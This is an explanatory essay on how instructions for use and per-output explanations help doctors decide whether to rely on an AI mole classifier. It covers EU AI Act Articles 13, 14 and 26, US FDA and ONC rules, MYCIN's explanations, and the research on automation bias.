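# Instructions for use and explanations as aids to relying on AI outputs

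## Two kinds of help for people who use AI outputs

Instructions for use and explanations both help people decide whether to act on an AI system's output. Instructions for use describe the system's purpose, how well it performs, where it fails and how to operate it. An explanation offers a reason for a specific output. Both exist because people act on outputs they cannot fully check, sometimes because they lack the expertise and sometimes because nobody can follow the steps from the input to the result.

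### The people involved

We will use an invented example throughout. A company develops a tool that classifies photographs of moles and sells it to primary-care clinics. The concern is melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer that doctors need to catch early. A doctor photographs a mole through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifying lens that shows structures under the surface of the skin, and the tool returns either "suspicious" or "not suspicious". The doctor would normally refer the patient to a dermatologist after a "suspicious" result and send the patient home after a "not suspicious" one.

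The company is the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. The clinic is the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority in the course of its work. The doctor is the user, who sees the output and decides what to do with it. The patient is the person affected, who did not choose the tool and may never see its output but is the first to be harmed by a wrong decision.

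The terms "provider" and "deployer" come from the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives their definitions. The Act has no separate term for the doctor. In a large hospital, the hospital is the deployer, while in a one-doctor practice the doctor is both deployer and user. The Act defines instructions for use as information for the deployer, so a doctor employed by a clinic may see them only if the clinic passes them on.

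In *Exploring the feasibility of an artificial intelligence based clinical decision support system* (Helenason, Ekström and colleagues, 2024), fifteen primary-care doctors tried a real tool of this kind on a simulated patient. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) pooled eleven studies that had tested dermatologists, AI or both on patients in the clinic. On average, the AI systems detected 80.9% of melanomas and the dermatologists 78.6%, and each correctly cleared about three quarters of the other lesions. The AI results ranged from 16.4% of melanomas detected to 100%. Nine of the eleven studies had admitted only patients with suspicious or pigmented lesions, so the figures may not apply to an ordinary clinic. Only one study in the pooled figures measured dermatologists working with the AI. There is much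 more evidence on how well such tools classify moles than on how well doctors decide when they can see a tool's output.

### Information about the system and information about one output

The provider of the mole classifier writes the instructions once, and the clinic's staff read them before the patient arrives. The instructions might specify that the tool is for adults, that it needs a photograph taken through a dermatoscope, that the provider never tested it on moles under the nails, and how many melanomas it missed in testing. An explanation appears on the screen with the output, at the moment of decision, and concerns only the mole being classified. It might be a coloured overlay marking the parts of the photograph that supposedly affected the classification most, or a line of text such as "irregular border, several colours".

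Instructions for use and explanations could each expose a bad output. A doctor who has read the instructions knows to set aside a "not suspicious" result for a mole under a toenail. A doctor who sees the overlay highlight a pen mark next to the mole has grounds to doubt that particular result, which instructions written months earlier could not have provided. But doctors can't learn from the overlay how often the tool errs, or from the stated error rate which of today's outputs is wrong.

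In *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, Liao and Wortman Vaughan (2023) make a related distinction between functional understanding, which is knowing what a system can do, and mechanistic understanding, which is knowing how it works. In their view, documentation mainly supports functional understanding and explanations mainly support mechanistic understanding. This distinction only partly matches the one between instructions and explanations. Instructions may include a paragraph on how the classifier works in general, which is mechanistic but is not about any particular mole. A confidence score, such as "87% likely to be harmless", accompanies a single output but gives no reason for it, so it is not an explanation in the sense used here. Liao and Wortman Vaughan also treat communicating uncertainty as a separate approach.

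They also point out that different people need different things from transparency. Users need to understand an application well enough to trust and rely on it to the right degree, while people affected by it may need to know what recourse they have. In the mole example, the provider writes the instructions for the clinic and designs the explanation for the doctor, so neither is much help to a patient who wants to contest a missed diagnosis.

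### Trust and reliance

Trust is the attitude of expecting a system to perform well, and reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output. Overreliance is following a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one.

The distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour owes much to Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people work with automated machinery. They add that trust matters only when a person is uncertain of the outcome and stands to lose by it. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it. Conversely, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much. A survey in which doctors report high trust in the mole classifier is therefore weak evidence of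 what they do when it returns "not suspicious".

Crossing the correctness of the output with the doctor's response gives four cases:

| | The doctor follows the output | The doctor rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| The output is right | Appropriate reliance: the tool flags a melanoma and the doctor refers the patient | Underreliance: the tool flags a melanoma and the doctor sends the patient home |
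| The output is wrong | Overreliance: the tool clears a melanoma and the doctor sends the patient home | Appropriate reliance: the tool clears a melanoma and the doctor refers the patient anyway |

The same four cases arise when the mole is harmless, but the stakes are lower. Overreliance then leads to an unneeded referral, some anxiety and perhaps a small scar.

Both kinds of failure are older than AI. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. The literature on automation often calls these failures "misuse" and "disuse". In product law, however, "misuse" means use outside the purpose the provider intended, and the word has only that sense from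 here on.

### Where instructions came from

Makers needed written instructions once they sold complicated machines to people they would not meet. *James Watt's 1778 Instruction Book* (Robertson, 2021) describes an early example, a slim volume of engravings, taken from Watt's own design drawings, that let distant workmen assemble a steam engine to his specifications. Watt's firm also produced a practical guide, which survives in a copy of 1780. According to the National Library of Scotland's *Directions for Erecting and Working the Newly-invented Steam Engines* page, the guide covers everything from building the engine house to how much tallow to use for greasing the pistons.

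Hazard warnings came later, mostly because the law required them. Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2019), in *Efficient Warnings, Not “Wolf or Puppy” Warnings*, trace the history of American warnings from a 1927 act that made sellers label a dozen of the most toxic chemicals, such as sulfuric acid, with the word "poison". Congress went further in 1938, after an untested drug with a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people, many of them children. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the new law required drug labels to carry adequate directions for safe use and also brought medical devices under control. Warnings on cigarette packs followed in 1966, the first for a product that posed no immediate danger, and by the 1980s warnings were widespread.

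Instructions for AI systems follow both traditions, since they cover how to operate the product and what can go wrong with it. The legal term "instructions for use" is also borrowed from medical-device law, which defined it in nearly the same words as the AI Act, except that the intended reader was the user rather than the deployer.

### Where explanations came from

Explanations of single outputs have a shorter history, and much of it starts with debugging. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN to advise doctors on infections and the drugs to treat them. It was an expert system, a program that reasons with rules collected from human specialists. One rule was roughly: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard stain) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

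*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by members of the project, describes how the explanations came about. Edward Shortliffe had added a command called RULE, which displayed the current rule in LISP, the system's programming language. At the group's weekly meetings, the researchers realised that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a doctor. Randall Davis then renamed the command WHY, extended it so that a doctor could follow the whole chain of reasoning, and added a second command, HOW.

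*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a sample session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program answers that it is trying to find the category of the organism. It lists what it has already established (gram-negative, rod-shaped, able to live with or without oxygen) and the rule it is trying to complete: if the infection did not begin in hospital, there is strong evidence for a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY gives the reason for finding the category, which is to identify the organism. HOW shows the support for any fact on the list. The organism's tolerance of oxygen was inferred using another rule, and the stain result came from the doctor's answer to question 11.

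These explanations were translations of the rules the program was using. A modern image classifier contains no such rules, so its developers have to produce explanations some other way. Even MYCIN's explanations were incomplete, because its rules linked evidence to conclusions without including the medical mechanism behind each link. This was a serious gap for students, who did not already know the rules.

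The MYCIN researchers gave five overlapping reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. They thought doctors had to understand a program's advice because doctors are morally and legally responsible for it. Their survey of 200 physicians found that good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. The five reasons seem worth keeping apart, because acceptance and persuasion are about getting users to agree with the system, and an explanation could do that very well without helping anyone notice that the system is wrong.

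### The argument that informed users decide well

The case for relying on these two aids to protect people from bad outputs comes down to five steps:

1. Users often cannot judge an output unaided.
2. Information exists that separates good outputs from bad.
3. Providers supply that information fully and truthfully.
4. Users read it, understand it and act on it.
5. Therefore informed users accept right outputs and reject wrong ones.

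The AI Act reflects much of this reasoning. *Recital 72* of its preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives EU legislators' reason for wanting instructions, which is that certain AI systems are opaque and complex. Providers are to describe a system's capabilities, its limitations and the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it creates risks, in terms suited to what deployers can be expected to know. This should help deployers choose the right system and use it correctly.

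The economists Robinson and colleagues give three more general reasons why a government might prefer informing people to prohibiting a product. First, information is a public good, so it is efficient for one body to gather it and distribute it to everyone. Second, people differ in how much risk they face and how much they value a product, and informed people can weigh both in a way that a uniform rule does not allow. Third, regulators cannot observe some choices, such as whether a patient takes a pill with food. The last two reasons apply easily to the mole classifier, because patients differ and no regulator is present when the doctor reads the screen. Robinson and colleagues add that informing people does not work if they cannot process the information they receive.

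They also weigh the good a warning does when it stops people who would be better off without the product against the harm it does when it stops people who would benefit from it. Their example of the harm is someone who hears that some seafood contains mercury and gives up fish altogether. A doctor who reads that the classifier misses some melanomas and then ignores it even when it is right makes the same mistake.

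The premises concern different people and can fail separately. It may be that nobody, including the provider, knows which moles the classifier gets wrong, or that the provider knows and leaves it out. Even if the document is complete, the doctor might never open it, or might read it and forget it within months. The argument also requires that the doctor cannot tell a melanoma from a harmless mole reliably enough alone, but can judge whether an overlay or a list of limitations gives good reason to doubt the tool.

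The conclusion, step 5, is also demanding, because it requires the doctor's response to each mole to change with the correctness of the output. A doctor who always follows the classifier doesn't meet this requirement, since she accepts its wrong outputs along with its right ones. Neither does a doctor who refers every patient regardless of the output, who sends no melanoma home but gets no use from the tool.

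## What the law requires instructions for use to contain

The third step of the argument is that providers supply the information fully and truthfully. EU law makes this a duty for high-risk AI systems, which the AI Act regulates most strictly because of where people use them. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear", as well as relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers. They must also contain at least the listed items, which range from the provider's address to the handling of logs.

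The mole classifier would almost certainly be high-risk, because it is a type of medical device that an outside body must assess before it goes on sale. The rules for such products apply only from 2 August 2028 under the amending regulation on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, so no provider has yet had to write instructions under Article 13. The sample entries below are illustrations with made-up figures.

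### What the tool is for and how well it works

| Item in Article 13 | Vague entry | Usable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's identity and contact details | "Contact your distributor with any questions." | "[Company name and address.] To report a wrong result, ring the safety line, which our staff answer on weekdays from 8 to 6." |
| Intended purpose | "Supports skin health." | "Helps primary-care doctors decide whether to refer an adult with a mole to a dermatologist. Not for moles under the nails, and not for patients to use alone." |
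| Accuracy and its metrics | "90% accurate in clinical testing." | "We tested the tool on 4,000 moles at nine primary-care clinics. It flagged 180 of the 200 melanomas and cleared 3,040 of the 3,800 harmless moles." |
| Circumstances that lower accuracy | "Poor image quality may affect results." | "When we photographed the same 200 melanomas slightly out of focus, the tool flagged 142 of them instead of 180." |
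| Known or foreseeable risks | "No device is perfect. Use clinical judgement." | "The tool misses about one melanoma in ten. Refer any patient whose mole has changed recently, even if the result is 'not suspicious'. The tool also accepts ordinary phone photographs, but we have not tested it on them." |
| Performance for particular groups | "Suitable for all skin types." | "Only 6 of the 200 melanomas were on dark skin. The tool flagged 4 of them, which is too few cases to give a reliable rate." |
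| Input data | "Use high-quality images." | "Take the photograph through a dermatoscope, with the whole mole in the frame and no pen marks on the skin. We trained the tool on photographs from dermatology clinics, where melanoma is more common than in primary care." |

The accuracy entry is the easiest to get wrong. In the sample test, the tool was right about 3,220 of the 4,000 moles, or 80.5%. A program that labeled every mole harmless would have been right about 3,800, or 95%, while missing every melanoma. A single accuracy figure can therefore make a useless product look better than a useful one. The usable entry gives two rates: the share of melanomas that the tool flags (its sensitivity, here 90%) and the share of harmless moles that it clears (its specificity, here 80%). The vague entry would be true if the provider meant sensitivity and false if it meant overall accuracy. Article 13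 requires providers to state their metrics but lets them choose which ones to use.

A doctor cannot work out from these two rates alone how likely a flagged mole is to be a melanoma, because that also depends on how common melanoma is among the moles examined. In the sample test, one mole in twenty was a melanoma. The tool flagged 940 moles, of which 180, or about one in five, were melanomas. If only one mole in a hundred were a melanoma in an ordinary clinic, the tool would flag 36 of the 40 melanomas among 4,000 moles, along with 792 harmless moles. About one flagged mole in 23 would then be a melanoma. Article 13 covers the accuracy "which can be expected" as well as the accuracy in testing. A clinic could reasonably take this to mean figures for patients like its own, but the text does not settle the point.

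The entries on circumstances and risks cover only what the provider knows or could foresee, and nothing on the list expressly requires a provider to say what it has not tested. The provider of the mole classifier could probably foresee that some doctors will photograph toenails, but it has no toenail results to report. A sentence saying so may be the most useful one in the document for a doctor looking at a toenail, and the general duty to be complete arguably requires one. The risk entry must also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is why the sample mentions phone photographs.

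Providers have to report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", though it is hard to see how a provider could call this inappropriate for a tool that examines skin. AESIA's *Transparency guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, interprets this item of Article 13 as ensuring that the system does not act unfairly towards people. That aim is worthwhile, but a doctor with a dark-skinned patient also needs to be told how often the tool is wrong for such patients, or that the provider doesn't know.

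The item on input data also applies only "when appropriate". It requires providers to give specifications for the input data "or" other relevant information about the data sets they used for training and testing. On a literal reading, a provider could describe the photographs it wants from the clinic without saying where its training photographs came from. The sample entry includes both because the specifications help the doctor take a better photograph, and the origin of the training data gives her a reason for caution even when the photograph is good.

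### What the outputs mean

| Item in Article 13 | Vague entry | Usable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to explain outputs | "Uses explainable AI." | "The coloured overlay marks the parts of the photograph that change the score most when the software covers them. It does not show why those parts matter. We have not tested whether it helps doctors notice wrong results." |
| Help in interpreting outputs | "Consult a specialist if the result is suspicious." | "'Suspicious' does not mean that the patient probably has melanoma. We set the tool to flag moles readily so that it misses few melanomas. In our test, about one flagged mole in five was a melanoma." |

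Article 13 requires both of these items only "where applicable". It attaches no such condition to the intended purpose, the accuracy figures, the circumstances that affect them, the known risks, the oversight measures or the maintenance needs. A provider therefore has more room to leave out the items closest to explanations.

How much room this leaves depends on what "where applicable" means. On a narrow reading, the provider describes only the explanatory features the system has, so a classifier with no explanatory overlay needs no entry. On a broader reading, the provider must supply something whenever an explanation would be relevant to the user. AESIA leans towards the broader reading. It says that the instructions should, if required, detail the features and parameters the system uses to make decisions, so that deployers can evaluate its internal logic. It also recommends counterfactuals,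 which describe what would have changed the outcome. In one of its running examples, a system grants financial aid to families, and a counterfactual would describe the circumstances in which a rejected family could have received the aid.

The narrow reading fits the wording better. The item concerns the system's "technical capabilities and characteristics" for providing explanatory information, and a provider cannot describe capabilities that its system lacks. A deployer who wanted more could turn to the first paragraph of Article 13, which has no "where applicable" qualifier and requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

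But people can interpret an output without knowing what produced it. A doctor can know what "suspicious" means, how often that label is right and what to do next without knowing what in the photograph led to it. A provider therefore seems able to comply with Article 13 without explaining individual outputs. If it does explain them, no item on the list expressly requires evidence that the explanations are faithful (that they correctly describe what produced the outputs) or that they improve anyone's decisions.

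AESIA defines a transparent system as one that everyone who creates it or interacts with it can fully interpret and understand. No modern image classifier meets that definition. The Act sets a much lower standard, requiring only that a system be "sufficiently" transparent for deployers to use its output.

### Changes, oversight, upkeep and logs

| Item in Article 13 | Vague entry | Usable entry |
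|---|---|---|
| Planned changes | "The software may update from time to time." | "We retrain the tool every January. We release the new version only if it flags at least 178 of the 200 melanomas in our fixed test, and we send clinics the new figures 30 days beforehand." |
| Oversight measures | "A qualified professional should supervise use." | "The screen shows the result only after the doctor has recorded a provisional decision. The doctor can overrule the tool with one click. Each month, have a second doctor review 20 moles that the tool cleared." |
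| Resources, lifetime and maintenance | "Keep your equipment in good condition." | "Needs a tablet with 8 GB of memory and an internet connection. Clean the lens daily and photograph the colour card every Monday. We will support the tool until the end of 2033." |
| Logs | "The tool keeps a record of its use." | "For each mole, the tool stores the photograph, the result, the software version and the doctor's decision. Export these records from the Archive menu each month." |

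The item on planned changes covers only changes that the provider fixed in advance, at the time of the first conformity assessment (the check that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale). A provider that fixed none has nothing to report under this item. AESIA interprets the item more broadly, as a duty to keep deployers informed of the changes the provider makes, and adds that performance can also degrade when the input data change. For example, performance might drop when a clinic buys a new dermatoscope, even if nobody changes the software.

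Retraining also makes much of the document out of date. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* page separates stable information, such as the intended purpose and contact details, from information that depends on the particular model, such as accuracy, risks and performance for groups. Every January, the mole classifier's provider has to rewrite the entries that help a doctor decide whether to trust a result. AESIA suggests that providers generate many of the entries automatically to keep them up to date with the software.

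The item on oversight includes any technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs, and it is not qualified by "where applicable". If the provider counts the overlay as an oversight measure, it must describe the overlay under this item, even if it decides that the item on explanations does not apply.

AESIA's example of a smart insulin pump also shows why contact details belong in the instructions. An alarm alerts a medical manager that a patient's next dose is unusual even though the blood readings are similar to earlier ones. The manager opens a request with the provider, decides on medical grounds what to do about the dose, and contacts the patient to look for causes that the system does not take into account. A postal address would satisfy the wording of Article 13 but would be of little use to this manager. AESIA recommends an online channel that records each request and its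 history.

### The clinic's duty to follow the instructions

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of high-risk AI systems must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system in accordance with its instructions. This gives the provider's wording legal weight, unlike the instructions for most products, which the buyer may ignore. For example, "take the photograph through a dermatoscope" creates an obligation that an inspector can check, while "use clinical judgement" adds almost nothing to what a clinic already has to do.

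The clinic must put the instructions into practice, for example by buying the right dermatoscopes, training the doctors and putting a note about toenails beside the screen. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must also make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. Article 26 lets the clinic organise its own staff and resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. The clinic may therefore choose which doctor does the monthly review, but it is less clear that it may skip the review.

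Deployers must also monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. If a clinic has reason to think that the tool may present a risk even when doctors use it as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using the tool. This is a sensible safeguard against wrong instructions, but a single clinic may struggle to notice that they are wrong. Suppose the clinic checks 500 moles a year and five are melanomas. At the stated sensitivity of 90%, the tool would miss one melanoma every two years on average. If its sensitivity were actually 70%, it would miss three. The two extra misses could easily be due to chance, and the clinic would learn of them only when the patients came back.

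The logs could help, especially if the provider pooled them across clinics. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months looks short for this tool, since a melanoma it misses may not be discovered until much later.

Article 26 does little for the patient. It requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, but only if the system belongs to Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses such as recruitment and policing. The mole classifier is high-risk because it is a regulated product, so this duty does not cover it. Medical law may require the doctor to tell the patient anyway.

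### Overseers who are aware of automation bias

Doctors at a clinic that follows every instruction may still accept whatever the system shows. The European Commission's *Article 14* page covers this risk under human oversight. The provider must supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output automatically. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

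The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The sample entry above has both kinds. The software hides the result until the doctor has recorded a provisional decision, and the clinic organises the monthly review. The clinic learns what the provider expects of it from the instructions that Article 13 requires.

Awareness is a modest goal, because a doctor may know that people defer to machines and still defer to this one at the end of a long clinic. A provider could add "Beware of automation bias" to the instructions and argue that this enables the doctor to remain aware of the bias. The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Nobody may act on an identification from such a system until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law can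 waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. A second check does not depend on how well one person resists the tendency to defer to the output. Article 14 does not require one when a doctor reads "not suspicious" and sends the patient home.

Article 26 adds that the clinic must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This requirement became more important in July 2026, when the amending regulation relaxed the general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to help their staff develop AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

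### The technical file

Providers also have to draw up technical documentation. Under the Act's text as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, it must show that the system complies with the Act and give authorities and outside assessment bodies the information they need to check this. The appliedAI Institute notes that this documentation and the instructions for use contain similar information but have different readers. A provider writing the instructions has to consider what the deployer knows, which is not a concern when writing for specialist assessors.

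In the mole example, the technical file might list the results at each of the nine test clinics, the settings of every training run and the reasons for choosing the threshold. The instructions would reduce this to a few rates and warnings, and Article 13 entitles the clinic using the tool only to the instructions. If the provider leaves out of them that the tool did badly at one test clinic, the clinic using it can't find this out from the file, and its patients depend on an assessor noticing the omission.

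The July 2026 amendments let small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones, complete the technical file in a simplified form. They don't allow this for the instructions, so a two-person start-up must give the clinic as much information as a multinational must.

### Dates, standards and guidelines

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amending regulation, changed when these duties begin but not the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 26. The high-risk rules now apply to the sensitive uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in the regulated products of Annex I from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

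Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A provider that starts selling the mole classifier in 2027 and never redesigns it might therefore never owe a private clinic instructions under Article 13, but it would still owe instructions under medical-device law.

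Second, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act does. In those cases it may limit some of the Act's requirements, including those in Article 13 but not those in Article 26. If the Commission decides that the instructions medical-device law already requires are good enough, some of the items above would no longer apply to the mole classifier, but the clinic would still have to follow the instructions it receives.

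One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, says that the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

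The draft standard that matters most for instructions is prEN 18229. At the end of 2025, AESIA still referred to a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, but there are now three parts:

- **Logging.** CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page for Part 1 shows that the draft went out for comment in May 2026 and gives May 2027 as the expected date of publication. The draft ties the keeping of logs to the harm in question. Where the harm is irreversible, logs must last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. For a missed melanoma, that could mean years instead of the six-month minimum in Article 26.
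- **Transparency.** Part 2 is the closest match to Article 13. The CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry describes it as covering terms, concepts, requirements and guidance for providers in any sector.
- **Human oversight.** The German standards institute published Part 3 as a draft in August 2026. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it, as well as clauses on training material and instructions for use.

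The clause on testing could make Article 14 considerably more demanding in practice. To test for automation bias, a provider has to watch doctors use the tool, including on moles the tool gets wrong, and can no longer rely on a warning in the manual. But the text is still a draft, and following a harmonised standard is voluntary.

The European Commission also plans to publish guidelines in 2026 on the high-risk requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers, according to its notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. In May 2026 it published a draft on the preliminary question of which systems are high-risk, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*. The draft describes the guidelines on requirements as still to come and notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. For now,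 the meaning of "where applicable" remains open to interpretation.

### Models that other companies build on

The provider of the mole classifier may have built its product on a general-purpose model, as many companies now do. Such a model can do a wide range of tasks. One example is a large language model that also handles images. Article 53 of the Act requires the developers of these models to give documentation to companies that want to build on them. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, while Article 13 does not apply yet.

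The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own legal obligations. Annex XII sets out the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is intended to perform, the acceptable uses, the architecture, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the technical means of integrating the model, and information about the training data. The list does not include an error rate for any particular task. A company that builds a mole classifier on such a model would learn how to connect to it and how large an image it accepts, but would have to find out for itself how many melanomas the classifier misses.

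Information can therefore get lost at two points, between the model developer and the company that builds the classifier, and between that company and the clinic. The Act tries to prevent the first loss by also requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, including models, to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. There are no harmonised standards for general-purpose models either. The European Parliament's briefing reports that the Commission had not requested any by October 2026 and instead pointed developers to a voluntary code of practice, which does not carry the same presumption of compliance.

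### The United States

American law splits the subject between two agencies. The FDA regulates the labelling of medical devices, including those that contain AI. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that covers transparency, among other topics. *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described the guidance as a draft in May 2026. The FDA lists the final version on the lower-priority B-list of one of its guidance agendas. Even a final version would consist of recommendations.

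The FDA has gone further on planned changes. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the agency's final guidance of August 2025 on predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer describes future updates in a plan and, once the FDA has authorised it, can make those updates without a new application for each one. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* adds that such a plan includes performance requirements and labelling or notification requirements for the changes. This is close to the sample entry on annual retraining, with its fixed test and its notice to clinics. It also gives the manufacturer a practical reason to write such an entry, because without a plan the update may need a new application.

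The second agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. For a short time, it had the American rule most like Article 13. Its HTI-1 rule (ONC, 2024) revised the criteria for decision support, the features that advise clinicians on what to do. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule and its repeal, certified software with a predictive tool had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users from January 2025. These included the tool's developer and funder, its intended purpose and patients, its known risks and limitations, its training data, its validation and performance, and plans for its maintenance and monitoring.

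The list of source attributes overlaps heavily with Article 13, but the EU's instructions go to the deployer, whereas the source attributes were supposed to be available to users inside the software. Healthcare Dive reported when the rule came out, however, that only a limited set of identified users would have access. The duty was also narrower in scope. *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (Covington, 2026) explains that it applied to tools supplied as part of certified health software, so a mole classifier sold separately to a clinic would have fallen outside it.

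ONC has abolished the requirement. In December 2025 it proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and drop the source attributes, which it called the AI "model card" requirements after the short summaries that developers publish about their models. The final rule came out in October 2026. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that ONC scaled back the proposal significantly, removing only 14 criteria. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) confirms that the final rule still removed the AI requirements. Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026), almost exactly two years after the source attributes became compulsory. Developers may still publish the information,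 and hospitals can require it in their contracts.

According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI and a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The second reason bears on the argument that informed users decide well. But a lack of demonstrated benefit after a year is weak evidence that there was none, especially if few clinicians knew the information was there. The EU has not demonstrated a benefit either. Its legislators wrote a longer and more careful list on the assumption that deployers will use it.

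## Intended purpose, misuse and responsibility

Instructions for use also help to settle who is responsible for a bad decision. If the provider of the mole classifier has written "not for moles under the nails", a doctor who uses it on a mole under a toenail is using it outside its intended purpose, and the provider can point out that it warned her. How far the warning excuses the provider depends largely on whether the provider could have foreseen and prevented the misuse.

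### Where the intended purpose ends

Article 3 of the AI Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider specifies this use in the instructions, sales material and other statements, and technical documentation. So if the instructions for an AI tool exclude rashes but a salesperson tells clinics that it works on them, the exclusion carries less weight.

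Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. Such misuse can occur even when the user is neither careless nor malicious.

The sample instructions describe a tool for primary-care doctors and exclude patients acting alone, so a patient who checks a mole at home is using the tool outside its intended purpose. The provider can easily foresee this use if it offers the tool as a phone app, and less easily if the software runs only on tablets that it leases to clinics. The patient has no duty under the Act to follow the instructions, because people who use a system for personal, non-professional reasons are not deployers. She may never have seen the instructions, since providers write them for deployers.

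A doctor with the right training and equipment might use the tool on a rash, which it isn't intended to assess. The tool will still return "suspicious" or "not suspicious", since it has no other outputs, and the doctor could mistake "not suspicious" for a valid assessment of the rash. The provider should certainly foresee this misuse, because the doctor already has the dermatoscope in her hand and the patient is asking about his skin.

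Suppose instead that a clinic drops the doctor's review, so a receptionist takes the photographs and patients with a "not suspicious" result go home without seeing a doctor. The photographs and the medical question are the same as before, but this use is outside the intended purpose because that purpose includes the conditions of use. The tool is meant to help a doctor decide. A clinic that keeps the doctor but gives her ten seconds per result is harder to classify, because she still nominally makes the decision.

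Using the results to set life-insurance premiums is furthest from the stated purpose. A provider that sells only to clinics might fairly say it could not have foreseen this use. Its case would be weaker if its brochure offered "insights for insurers", which might even bring insurance within the intended purpose.

### Misuse and overreliance are different problems

Psychologists who study automation define misuse differently from the AI Act. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse. They used "misuse" to mean overreliance, which the Act's definition mostly does not cover.

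| Parasuraman and Riley's term | What they meant | Mole classifier | Under the AI Act's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | A person chooses to switch automation on or off | The doctor runs the tool on a mole | Intended use, if the conditions match |
| Misuse | Overreliance on automation | The doctor accepts a wrong "not suspicious" result | Usually still intended use |
| Disuse | Neglect or underuse of automation, often after false alarms | The doctor ignores the tool because it flags so many harmless moles | Not misuse |
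| Abuse | Designers or managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on human performance | The clinic drops the doctor's review | Misuse by the clinic, and probably foreseeable |

A doctor who accepts every result from an AI tool may still be following its instructions exactly. She photographs the right kind of mole with the right device and makes the decision herself, but she always agrees with the tool. A provider that looked only for misuse in the legal sense would overlook her, although the rules on automation bias are meant to help doctors like her.

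Parasuraman and Riley's category of abuse covers poor decisions about what to automate, which they argued can lead operators to over-rely on a system or neglect it. An investigation that starts with the doctor's mistake should therefore also look at who decided how many patients she would see in an hour.

### Design first, warnings last

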